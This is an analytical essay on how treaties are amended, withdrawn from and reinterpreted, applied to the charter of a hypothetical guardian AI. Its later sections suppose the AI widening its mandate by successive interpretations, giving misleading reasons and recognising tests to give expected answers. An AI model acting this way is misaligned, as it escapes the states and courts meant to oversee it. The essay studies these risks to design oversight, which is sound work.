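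According to the declaration, members have a duty to keep cooperating, but "it is not the purpose of the Organization to compel" a member to stay if exceptional circumstances lead it to withdraw. Two of the examples concern amendments. A member may leave if an amendment it did not agree to changes its rights and obligations and it cannot accept the result, or if the Assembly or a review conference approves an amendment that then fails to get the necessary ratifications.

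Allowing withdrawal after a failed amendment protects states that wanted the change, most obviously when a permanent member vetoed it. Small states had wanted an unrestricted right to leave, and the declaration gave them only part of it. Leaving is also a poor remedy for a blocked reform, since a state that leaves gives up its vote on the next attempt.

The declaration is not part of the UN Charter, and no state has relied on it to escape an amendment, but it would still carry legal weight. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, and the declaration is good evidence that they did, at least in exceptional cases. Only Indonesia has tried to leave the UN. It announced its withdrawal in January 1965 in protest at Malaysia's seat on the Security Council, and returned in September 1966.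 The UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to apply again.

Even a state that left the UN permanently would not be wholly beyond its reach. The sixth principle in the UN Charter requires the organisation to ensure that non-members also act in line with the Charter's principles, as far as is necessary for peace and security. The founders evidently thought that a body meant to prevent wars could not ignore the states outside it.

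### Terms for leaving the IAEA and the Montreal Protocol

Article XVIII(D) of the IAEA Statute (1956) expressly allows a member to withdraw, by writing to the depositary, whenever it is unwilling to accept an amendment. The Statute sets no notice period, and the member need not have voted against the amendment. A member that withdraws still owes its contribution to that year's budget and must honour its contracts for nuclear projects set up through the Agency.

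This right soon lost most of its importance, because the same paragraph lets any member leave for any reason from July 1962, five years after the Statute took effect. The General Conference approved the first amendment in 1961, so the special right to leave over an amendment mattered in practice for less than a year. It was probably more important as reassurance in 1956, when governments were deciding whether to join an agency that could change its rules without their consent.

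North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 over inspections, not an amendment. The Agency maintained that North Korea's inspection agreement, a separate treaty, was still in force. On that view, North Korea had given up its vote in the General Conference but still had to admit inspectors.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that dislikes an amendment can decline to ratify it, but it can escape an adjustment only by leaving the whole protocol. *Article 19* (UN Environment Programme, UNEP) allows a party to give notice of withdrawal once it has been under the first CFC limits for four years. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice. In *Decision II/6* (UNEP), the parties agreed in 1990 that the four years begin on the date the party had to start complying with those limits, not on the earlier date when it joined.

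The waiting periods make withdrawal a slow way to avoid an adjustment. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary's notice, so a party that gave notice of withdrawal on the day of that notice would still be bound by the adjustment for its first six months. The delay was longer in the early years. The first CFC limit began in July 1989, so a founding party that objected to the 1992 adjustment could not have given notice before July 1993 or left before July 1994. By then the new 25% limit would have applied to it for half a year.

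A state that refuses an amendment can also lose trade. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) controls trade with non-parties, and a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. From 2033, parties to the Kigali Amendment must stop trading HFCs with states outside it. Any of the 22 states still outside it that import their refrigerants will then have few sellers left.

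### Objections under the ship-safety convention

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Governments wrote the first version in 1914, after the sinking of the Titanic, and the present one in 1974. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers it.

Earlier shipping conventions had the same problem as the IAEA Statute. Amendments usually needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and the IMO observes that this was often more states than the convention had needed to enter into force. The 1974 convention could enter into force with 25 states, provided they had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. With 150 parties, a two-thirds rule would require 100 acceptances even for a technical change, such as a new lifeboat specification.

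The drafters therefore adopted tacit acceptance for most of the technical rules. The procedure is in Article VIII, which appears in i-law's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2004):

1. A government proposes a change, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before discussing it.
2. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, with all parties entitled to take part, adopts the text by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of the parties must be there.
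3. Governments have two years to object, or another period of at least one year if the committee chooses it by a two-thirds vote.
4. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

An objection exempts the government that makes it, and enough objections stop the change for everyone. Changes to the convention's articles, and to the general provisions in Chapter I of its annex, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only those that accept. Governments let silence count as acceptance only for the kind of rule that needs frequent updating. This has worked well enough that they have amended the 1974 text many times, as the IMO's *International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*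 notes. One set of changes, adopted in May 2004, was in force by July 2006.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to the countries where shipowners register their vessels. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over 40% of the world's tonnage, so they would need few allies to block a change. The tonnage test has the same rationale as the consumption test in the original Montreal Protocol, but it also favours the states with the most to lose from regulation.

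A government that objects to a change still faces consequences. Ships normally carry safety certificates from the country whose flag they fly, and ports accept them. Suppose a new rule requires better fire detectors and one country objects. Other governments no longer have to accept that country's certificates as proof of adequate fire detectors, though they must still honour them on other matters. The owners of its ships may find it cheaper to fit the new detectors than to argue in every port.

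SOLAS also has a milder option for a government that accepts a change but isn't ready for it. Before the change takes effect, the government may exempt itself for up to a year, and ports must keep accepting its certificates during that time. States that join the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* later must accept the text as amended, with all past changes included.

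### Rejections under the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which have nearly 200 parties, set out what governments must do to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's members, adopts amendments, which bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline. A rejection exempts only the state that makes it. No number of rejections can block the amendment for everyone, unlike objections under SOLAS.

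The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments added an alert level called a "pandemic emergency", an implementation committee and provisions on fair access to medicines and vaccines. The WHO formally notified governments on 19 September 2024, and most had ten months from then to reject the amendments. They entered into force on 19 September 2025.

The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In a joint statement that the US Department of Health and Human Services published, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, used vague language and compelled countries to adopt digital health documents. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes a much narrower effect and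 states that the recommendations the WHO's director-general makes in an emergency remain non-binding.

Three years earlier, the United States had itself proposed the package of changes that set off the negotiations, and it did not block the consensus in 2024. A new administration then reversed the American position during the period for rejections. France and the Soviet Union had also reversed their positions on the Security Council's enlargement, but they moved from opposition to support.

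Kennedy and Rubio added that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. The Regulations have their own list of parties, which can include states outside the organisation. The United States avoided the amendments by rejecting them in a letter, which it would have needed to do even after leaving the WHO.

Ten other states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Most were not really dissenters, since seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Germany's cabinet approved the necessary bill on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline, which left no time for parliament to vote. In 2022, governments had cut the period for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten. This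 brought the amendments into force sooner but probably increased the number of states outside them. Still, a slow parliament delayed the change only for its own country, while under the IAEA Statute it can help delay a change for everyone.

Four states had also rejected the 2022 amendments, so at least three versions of the Regulations applied to different countries in late 2025. If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will use a category that some parties have not accepted. Health officials can probably cope, because the older kind of international alert still applies everywhere.

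A state may also reject only part of an amendment by accepting it with a reservation. If at least a third of the other parties object within three months and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the World Health Assembly can decide by majority that the reservation defeats the purpose of the Regulations. The state must then withdraw it or remain unbound by the amendment. Oddly, a state that rejects the entire amendment faces no such check.

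### Which parts of a guardian AI's mandate could allow exemptions

Shipping and health rules can work even when some states reject a change, because each state carries out its own share of the work, such as regulating ships under its flag or running checks at its airports. A guardian AI could treat states differently only where its own work can be divided by state in a similar way.

Suppose an amendment lets the guardian inspect laboratories that make synthetic DNA, and one small country opts out. Anyone who wanted to avoid inspection could then move there, so the extra risk could exceed that from the country's existing laboratories, which might be slight because there may be only two or three. Shipowners can also choose a lenient flag, but their ships must eventually call at another country's port, where officials can check them. A laboratory could build a dangerous virus without sending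 anything abroad until it was too late for other countries to prevent harm.

How much it matters that some members stay out also depends on the kind of harm. Damage from HFCs adds up tonne by tonne, so the Kigali Amendment achieves most of its purpose even with 22 parties outside it. But protection against an engineered pandemic can fail because of a single laboratory. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least protected place determines how safe everyone is.

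| Part of the mandate | Could one state be exempt? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of disease outbreaks or cyberattacks | Yes | Neighbours may suffer if the state misses a warning |
| Help with repairing power grids or computer networks | Yes | The state may still benefit from repairs next door |
| Local procedure, such as a judge's approval before an inspection | Within limits | A slow procedure could amount to a ban on inspections |
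| A ban on engineering pandemic viruses | No | Dangerous work would move to the exempt state |
| A ban on building a rival superintelligence | No | One success could affect everybody |
| The guardian's goals, its shutdown procedure and the states' voting rights | No | There is only one system to change |

The first two rows are shared services, which a state can decline. The third row concerns local rules, for which a charter could borrow the health regulations' check on reservations. A state would propose its own procedure, and the other states could refuse it if it defeated the purpose of the inspections. For instance, a state might require a judge's approval within 24 hours, but the others could refuse a procedure that gave the judge six months.

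Temporary exemptions are easier to accommodate. A government that needs a new law before inspectors can enter private buildings could have a year to pass it, as under SOLAS. But the delay would be hard to justify if the amendment responded to a danger that might arrive within that year.

A change to the undivided parts of the mandate has to bind every member or none. The objection about consent is already serious for the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, and this makes it much harder to answer.

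### Leaving a guardian AI that still acts

Withdrawal ends most treaty obligations because the state was carrying them out. A country that left the Montreal Protocol could allow its factories to make CFCs again. But a guardian AI would carry out its mandate directly, so its charter would have to settle whether the guardian stopped acting on a state that left. Any withdrawal clause in a draft for a global AI authority would have to settle this too if that authority controlled a guardian.

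If the guardian did stop, the states most likely to leave would be those planning to do what it was meant to prevent. A year's notice would warn the other states, but they would also know when the protection would end. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. If a technology could cause a worldwide catastrophe on its first use, a gap that long might be enough for one to happen.

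If the guardian continued to act on a state that had withdrawn, the state would lose its seat and its vote but remain under the guardian's power. It would be worse off than before it left, so the right to withdraw would be almost worthless. The UN Charter's principle on non-members is a partial precedent, but the UN depends on governments to enforce its decisions, and governments can hesitate or refuse, whereas a guardian might not.

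A charter could avoid some of this by letting a state leave the shared services and local programmes, and stop paying for them, while staying bound by a short list of protective prohibitions that apply everywhere. The state should keep its vote on those prohibitions, since it would still be subject to them. The drawback is that states would fight over what belonged on the list, because they could not opt out of anything on it.

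The possibility of exit also restrains majorities. IAEA members that want to change the Statute have to consider who might leave, and the IMO's members know that an unpopular rule will attract objections. A majority that controlled a guardian AI would have less to fear from a minority that couldn't leave. A charter could set the voting threshold according to how easily dissenters can avoid the change. A simple majority might be enough to add a warning service that any state can decline, while a new power over every state would need far broader agreement. The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for removing a power, since a state that loses the guardian's protection can often take its own precautions.

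## Change through interpretation and practice

A treaty can change without an amendment if its parties come to read the same words differently. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(b) adds later practice in applying the treaty "which establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that these rules are also customary law. They therefore apply to the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute, even though the Convention itself does not.

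Lawyers call this subsequent practice. The practice has to show that the parties agree, so one state's habit is not enough. A state that stays silent when it ought to object may count as agreeing. Practice is also supposed to interpret a treaty without amending it, though the two can be very hard to tell apart. An early draft of the Convention would have let practice modify a treaty, but governments deleted that article at the Vienna conference in 1968.

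### Abstentions in the Security Council

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The natural reading is that all five must vote yes, so an abstention would block a resolution just as a vote against it does. The French text, which is equally authoritative, supports this reading by referring to the votes of "all" the permanent members.

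Since its first months, the UN Security Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain so that it could pass. He said his abstention should not set a precedent, but other permanent members soon abstained in the same way.

In 1970, South Africa challenged the practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. The Security Council had asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained on it. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected this argument, finding that the Council's presidents and members had "consistently and uniformly" treated a voluntary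 abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution. A permanent member that wants to stop a resolution only has to vote no. The court added that the practice had continued unchanged after Article 27 was amended in 1965, and that UN members had generally accepted it.

That amendment made the practice more important, because the ten elected members can now supply all nine votes alone. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference with ten votes, none of them from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

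The court's reasoning was looser than the Convention's rule. It relied on "a general practice of that Organization", which was mostly the Council's own conduct, and did not try to show that every party to the UN Charter agreed. A body that interprets its own powers can therefore help create the evidence for its interpretation.

Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement. South Africa invoked this duty too, but the court replied that the Council would first have to determine that a dispute existed, and the Council had listed Namibia on its agenda as a "situation". Members can therefore avoid the duty by not using the word "dispute". Ryan notes that members rarely apply it.

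### Peacekeeping and the debate after a veto

The UN Charter provides for peaceful settlement in Chapter VI and for enforcement in Chapter VII, but it does not mention peacekeepers, who normally deploy with the host country's consent. The General Assembly created the first large force, the Emergency Force of 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed Security Council action on the Suez crisis. The Soviet Union refused to pay for that force, and both it and France refused to pay for a later one in the Congo. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that these costs were expenses of the UN, which all members must share.

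The two countries still did not pay. The UN Charter takes away a member's vote in the Assembly once its debts reach two years' contributions, but the Assembly avoided formal votes for most of its 1964 session so that it would not have to enforce this rule. The United States stopped insisting on the penalty in August 1965. The UN has since run dozens more peacekeeping operations, nearly all under the authority of the Council, where both countries hold vetoes. Practice and a court opinion established that the UN could send peacekeepers, but the dissenters came to accept this only on terms that let them block operations.

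In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly adopted its latest innovation, a rule that it must debate every veto within ten working days. A veto still defeats the resolution, and the state that cast it does not have to explain itself. Ryan thinks steps like this could make obstruction more politically damaging for the states responsible. The rule needed no ratification, so it avoided the obstacle that has discouraged formal reform of the veto.

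### How inspection powers grew after 1991

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq. The Congressional Research Service (2017) writes that the IAEA's annual inspections of declared facilities had almost entirely missed it.

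The IAEA could respond without amending its Statute, which lets the Agency apply whatever safeguards a state agrees to. Most of the detail is in separate agreements with each state. At the end of 1993, at the Board's request, the secretariat began a reform effort called Programme 93+2. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. The first contained measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors could visit. The reasoning was that inspectors must verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct.

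The other measures needed new legal authority. When the Board discussed a draft in June 1996, its chairman spoke of balancing the Agency's need for access against states' legitimate interests and constitutional duties, according to the IAEA. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and some research, and must let inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Each state decides whether to join, but one that joins while under comprehensive safeguards must accept all the measures in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

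By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, bringing the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol to 140, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). The protocol allows much more intrusive inspections, yet twice as many states have accepted it as have accepted the pending enlargement of the IAEA Board.

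One reason is that a protocol takes effect for each state separately, so a government benefits from joining early. The Agency can then work towards a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The Agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). But the states that most worry inspectors can stay out. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, applied it only provisionally and stopped in February 2021.

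The protocol is also becoming less optional in practice. Japan and the European Union both call the combination of a comprehensive agreement and the protocol the "current verification standard". Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

The small quantities protocol shows how far such pressure can go. It lets states with very little nuclear material suspend most inspections, and the Board tightened its standard text in 2005. By mid-2025, 86 states had the new text and 13 still had the old one. Those 13 keep their legal exemption, but the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for them, so they no longer have its assurance that they are complying.

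### Who benefits from informal change

Informal change has kept both texts usable. If every abstention had counted as a veto, permanent members would often have had to choose between endorsing a resolution they disliked and blocking it. If the IAEA had needed 121 ratifications to respond to Iraq, it might still not have them. Practice can also develop in small steps, so governments can see how a change works before they commit to it.

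The two cases involve very different kinds of consent, however. A state accepts an Additional Protocol through its own constitutional process, so the Agency does not impose it. No national legislature voted on the abstention rule. The permanent members could accept that rule easily because it gave each of them a third option without removing any they already had.

Informal change tends to favour whoever applies the text. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Western governments argued that civilians could not be safe while he held power, but Russia said the campaign had gone far beyond the mandate. The states doing the bombing decided in practice what the mandate meant, and Russia could not withdraw an authorisation it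 had allowed to pass. That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a reason.

The IAEA's secretariat has a less visible version of the same advantage. It now plans inspections around each state as a whole instead of facility by facility, and Russia and others worried about how much discretion this would give its staff. Staff write the plans and a Deputy Director General approves them. The IAEA maintains that its latest procedure does not change how anyone's rights or obligations are interpreted. It may well be right, since the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell for almost every state, but the officials who judged that the power had not grown are the same ones who use it.

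### When the guardian AI is the interpreter

*Treaty-Following AI* considers AI agents that obey the state deploying them except when an order would breach a designated treaty. These agents would interpret the treaty to restrain their own conduct, and their readings would not bind anyone else. A guardian AI's reading of its charter would also determine what it could do to other people, so misreading it would matter more.

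The paper explains how such an agent would apply Article 31. The agent would need a clear statement of the treaty's purpose, because a bare list of prohibitions is prone to loopholes. It would also have to follow later agreements and practice, and someone could fake the evidence of practice. The paper describes the Pravda network, a group of websites that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The paper proposes that agents rely only on authenticated records.

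The agents' own decisions could also become evidence of what a treaty means. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, and the paper suggests that a treaty could direct agents to follow one another's practice, so that their readings converge and are harder to manipulate. This might work for many agents serving rival states, because each government would have a reason to challenge the others' agents, but a single guardian would have only its own decisions to cite.

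Suppose a charter lets the guardian shut down a facility to stop an "imminent catastrophic risk" but doesn't define the phrase. The invented figures below show how its meaning could widen over four interpretations. Expected deaths are the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Reading | What the guardian stops | Time until harm | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
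|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A group about to release a finished virus | 1 week | 90% | 1 million | 900,000 |
| 2 | A group that has a design and has ordered the DNA | 3 months | 30% | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| 3 | Research that would make such a virus feasible | 2 years | 5% | 40 million | 2 million |
| 4 | A university course that teaches the methods | 10 years | 1% | 300 million | 3 million |

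The first reading fits the ordinary meaning of "imminent". For the second, the guardian sensibly reasons that it may be impossible to intercept a finished virus, so the word must cover the last reliable chance to act. For the third, it applies the same argument to research, which nobody can recall after publication. For the fourth, it appeals to the charter's purpose and points out that the course threatens more expected lives than the original attack did.

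Each step follows from the one before and appears to save more lives. But the probability of a catastrophe has fallen from 90% to 1%, so about 99 of every 100 courses the guardian closed would never have led to one. The states also never voted to give the guardian power over universities.

Human lawyers have also stretched the word "imminent". A US Justice Department paper on drone strikes, leaked in 2013, argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future. It argued this partly on the grounds that the government might have only a limited window to act, which resembles the guardian's second reading.

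A precise definition would not remove the problem, because if the charter said "within seven days", a group could keep its virus eight days from release. The guardian needs some room to interpret, so the charter has to limit how far it can use one interpretation to justify the next.

#### An outside court

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a special tribunal, so that humans have the final say on what the treaty means. An agent would then be less likely to act on what proponents of law-following AI call "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". The tribunal could rule on incidents and hypothetical cases. Under the charter in the example, judges could decide all four situations before the guardian faced any of them.

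In an emergency the court would probably rule after the guardian had acted, but it could still hold that the guardian's reading was wrong and must not guide later decisions. A harder problem is that the judges might depend on the guardian for their evidence. The paper also warns that a sufficiently skilled AI could justify its actions so cleverly that nobody would notice the flaw.

Courts can also move away from what a treaty's parties agreed, or lose the support of powerful states. The United States objected to how the World Trade Organization's appeals body used its powers, so it blocked new appointments. The body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A guardian AI's charter would need to prevent any single state from blocking the appointment of judges.

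#### Published interpretations

Publishing the guardian's reasons would help less than one might expect, because an AI's stated reasoning may not reflect how it decided. Its answers are easier to check than its reasoning. The paper suggests that states could test agents until they accepted the agents' conclusions, even without knowing how the agents reached them.

A global AI authority could do this by giving the guardian the same few hundred hypothetical cases every month and publishing any answers that changed. If the guardian began to approve closing the research laboratory in the third row, governments might find out before it closed a real one. The authority would have to keep some cases secret, because a guardian that recognised the test could give the expected answers.

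#### Interpretations that lapse

A charter could also make any wider reading expire after, say, 90 days unless the states confirmed it by the majority required for an amendment. The guardian could use a wider reading against an urgent threat but could not treat it as settled law and base a still wider one on it. The charter would also have to exclude the guardian's own conduct and the states' silence from subsequent practice. Treaty law permits this because the Convention's rules on interpretation are defaults that parties can replace.

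States might confirm every reading out of habit, as legislatures often do with emergency powers. They might also let a sound reading lapse because one bloc refused to vote for it, leaving a gap in protection. A lapse rule works only if someone other than the guardian decides when a reading is new. Otherwise the guardian could describe each expansion as an ordinary application of the old reading, and the 90 days would never begin.

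## How far the rules explain the record

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have changed its obligations at eight of their meetings since 1990. The UN and the IAEA have each completed only three rounds of amendments in about twice the time. The protocol's easier procedure could explain the difference, but so could the unusually strong reasons governments had to solve the problem it addressed.

| | Years in force | Formal changes completed | Time from adoption to taking effect | Who can block a change |
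|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | 81 | 3 rounds, the last in 1973 | 20 to 30 months | Any permanent member, or any 65 members |
| IAEA Statute | 69 | 3 amendments, the last in 1989 | 1 to 5 years, with two still waiting after 27 | Any 61 members |
| Montreal Protocol: adjustments | 37 | 7 rounds, the last in 2019 | 7 to 10 months | Any 67 parties, or about 26 industrialised ones |
| Montreal Protocol: amendments | 37 | 5 amendments, the last in 2019 | 19 to 27 months | Any 67 parties at adoption; afterwards 20 ratifications are enough |

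The figures for the Montreal Protocol assume that all 198 parties vote. Its amendments took about as long to enter into force as those to the UN Charter, although they needed only 20 ratifications and the Charter's needed ratification by two-thirds of UN members. The protocol can be changed quickly only through adjustments.

### Different results under the same rule

The ratification rule in Article 108 of the UN Charter has not changed since 1945, so it cannot by itself explain why members enlarged the Security Council in the 1960s but have not done so since. The politics have changed since 1963, when more than half the members wanted the same thing and had a text to vote on. Today's negotiators have neither a text nor a common demand. Growth in membership has made the rule harder to meet, but the present talks have stalled before reaching ratification.

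The IAEA's members likewise enlarged the Board three times under the same rule that has stalled the 1999 enlargement. A better comparison is the Beijing Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol's controls on HCFCs. The protocol's parties adopted it two months after the IAEA's General Conference approved the enlargement on 1 October 1999. Largely the same governments had to ratify both texts through the same national institutions. *Status of Ratification* (2014) reports that all 197 parties to the protocol at the time had ratified the Beijing Amendment by December 2014. By then, only 60 of the IAEA's roughly 160 members had accepted the enlargement, according to the agency's list of acceptances.

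National ratification is therefore slow, but it can succeed. A government that ratified the Beijing Amendment became a party to it within months, and one that stayed out risked losing its supply of HCFCs, which many air conditioners used. A government that accepted the IAEA amendment gained nothing until two-thirds of the members had done the same. The difference comes partly from the rules on entry into force and partly from trade.

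Even the adjustment procedure has produced uneven results. The parties adopted five rounds of adjustments in the 1990s and only two in the 27 years since. By 1999 they had set phase-out dates for most of the listed substances, so they had less left to tighten.

They were also more lenient with exemptions for methyl bromide than for CFCs. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* argues that exemptions came to depend less on the welfare of society and more on the market performance of particular users. The United States had little economic incentive to give up methyl bromide, and a procedure for setting a phase-out date could not create that incentive.

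### Different rules for the same subject

Within the ozone regime, adjustments have taken effect much sooner than amendments, even though both deal with the same subject and involve most of the same governments. Amendments usually make bigger changes, which could explain some of the difference. But when the parties used both procedures to deal with CFCs in London in 1990, the adjustment still took effect much sooner.

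In 1992 the parties used an adjustment to set limits on halons and CFCs that applied from January 1994. If they had instead put those limits in the amendment they adopted at the same meeting, which entered into force in June 1994, the limits would have started five months late and at first would have bound only the states that had ratified the amendment. It is harder to judge how much higher CFC production would have been, because some governments had already written their own laws.

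The difference in coverage lasted much longer. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Algeria accepted the London Amendment in October 1992 and Angola in June 2011, 21 years after the amendment was adopted. Some late ratifiers had also been late to join the protocol. Some countries have also been slow to ratify the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. Malta did so only in December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, although European Union law had restricted HFCs there for a decade.

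The best evidence that procedure matters comes from changes that almost nobody opposed. Correcting "seven" to "nine" in the UN Charter took 30 months. The IAEA amendment to allow two-year budgets has been pending for 27 years. A small adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, such as the 1995 change to the formula for HCFCs, normally takes effect in about eight months. The UN and IAEA changes were about as easy as a treaty change can be, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain these differences.

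### Why governments wanted to protect the ozone layer

The law professor Cass Sunstein compares the ozone problem with climate change. In both cases, the gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so the harm is difficult to reverse, and no country can make much progress alone. Yet the Montreal Protocol succeeded, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, achieved much less.

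The Montreal Protocol looked like a much better deal to the US government than Kyoto ever did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had been the only country to cut CFCs.

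Kyoto also had a slower amendment rule. Its Doha Amendment, which set targets for 2013 to 2020, needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Since Kyoto had both the harder problem and the slower rule, comparing it with the Montreal Protocol cannot show which did more damage.

The chemical industry also made the ozone problem easier to solve. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate. In March 1988, more than two years before the first adjustment, the largest producer, the American company DuPont, announced that it would stop making them. The leading producers could also expect to sell the substitutes.

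Substitutes and willing companies help to explain why rich countries acted, but not why nearly every other country joined. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. The main sanction was a ban on trading CFCs, and some products that used them, with countries outside the treaty.

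This ban grew stronger as more countries joined. Suppose a country earns $30 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs, and switching to a substitute would cost it $10 million a year. If treaty members buy a fifth of the refrigerators, staying out costs the country $6 million a year in lost sales, so it stays out. Once members buy more than a third, joining is cheaper. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes the same tipping point, after which the remaining countries had almost no choice but to join.

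A threat to cut off trade works only if members are willing to carry it out. In the ozone case, members had a reason to enforce the trade ban because it also protected their own manufacturers from competitors that still used CFCs. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that strong trade restrictions would be as credible or legitimate in a climate treaty. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, including some on individual gases.

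Poor countries had less to gain from early action and less money for new equipment. The Multilateral Fund helped by paying their agreed extra costs. In the 1990s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the fund as one of the protocol's four main innovations, along with the use of expert evidence, the procedure for tightening controls and the compliance system, and described the trade restrictions as novel too. All of these were in operation by the early 1990s, so nobody can observe how the ozone regime would have worked with only one of them.

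Barrett's account is better at explaining why states joined and stayed than how they tightened the limits so quickly. But membership and tightening are connected, because a party that left to avoid an adjustment would face the trade ban. If states could have left without penalty, a majority that tightened the limits too fast might have lost the countries whose factories it most needed to control. Adjustments probably worked as well as they did because the protocol had already made membership valuable.

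### Evidence from national constitutions

Political scientists have tested the effect of amendment rules on much larger samples of national constitutions. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All*, analysed 790 current and former constitutions. They compared how well amendment rates were predicted by features of the procedure, such as the size of the required majority, and by a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitude to changing the constitution. They measured amendment culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution, and this predicted the new rate better than the rules did. None of the rules had a statistically significant effect, and higher voting thresholds were associated with slightly more amendments.

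Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, disputes this result. A country that replaces its constitution often keeps the old amendment rule, so a stable amendment rate may reflect that unchanged rule rather than a lasting attitude. Ginsburg and Melton also included dictatorships, where requiring a two-thirds vote of the legislature may be no real obstacle to the ruler.

Tsebelis studied 103 democracies and scored each constitution by how many institutions must approve an amendment and by what majorities. Scores ran from about 0.5 for the constitutions that were easiest to amend to 1.75 for the hardest. His fitted equation implies that a country scoring 0.5 would amend its constitution in about 37% of years, and one scoring 1.5 in about 7%. Nearly all countries with strict rules amended rarely, while some with lenient rules amended often and others hardly ever. This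 fits the treaty record, in which a lenient rule made frequent change possible but the parties used it much less after 1999.

One of Tsebelis's findings fits the treaty record less well. He asked experts to rate the importance of each amendment, and found that strict rules had a clearer effect on important amendments than on minor ones. In the UN and the IAEA, however, minor changes also waited for years. The number of legislatures involved may explain the difference. A national government can get a harmless amendment through one parliament quickly, while a treaty amendment may have to wait until more than a hundred parliaments have made time for it.

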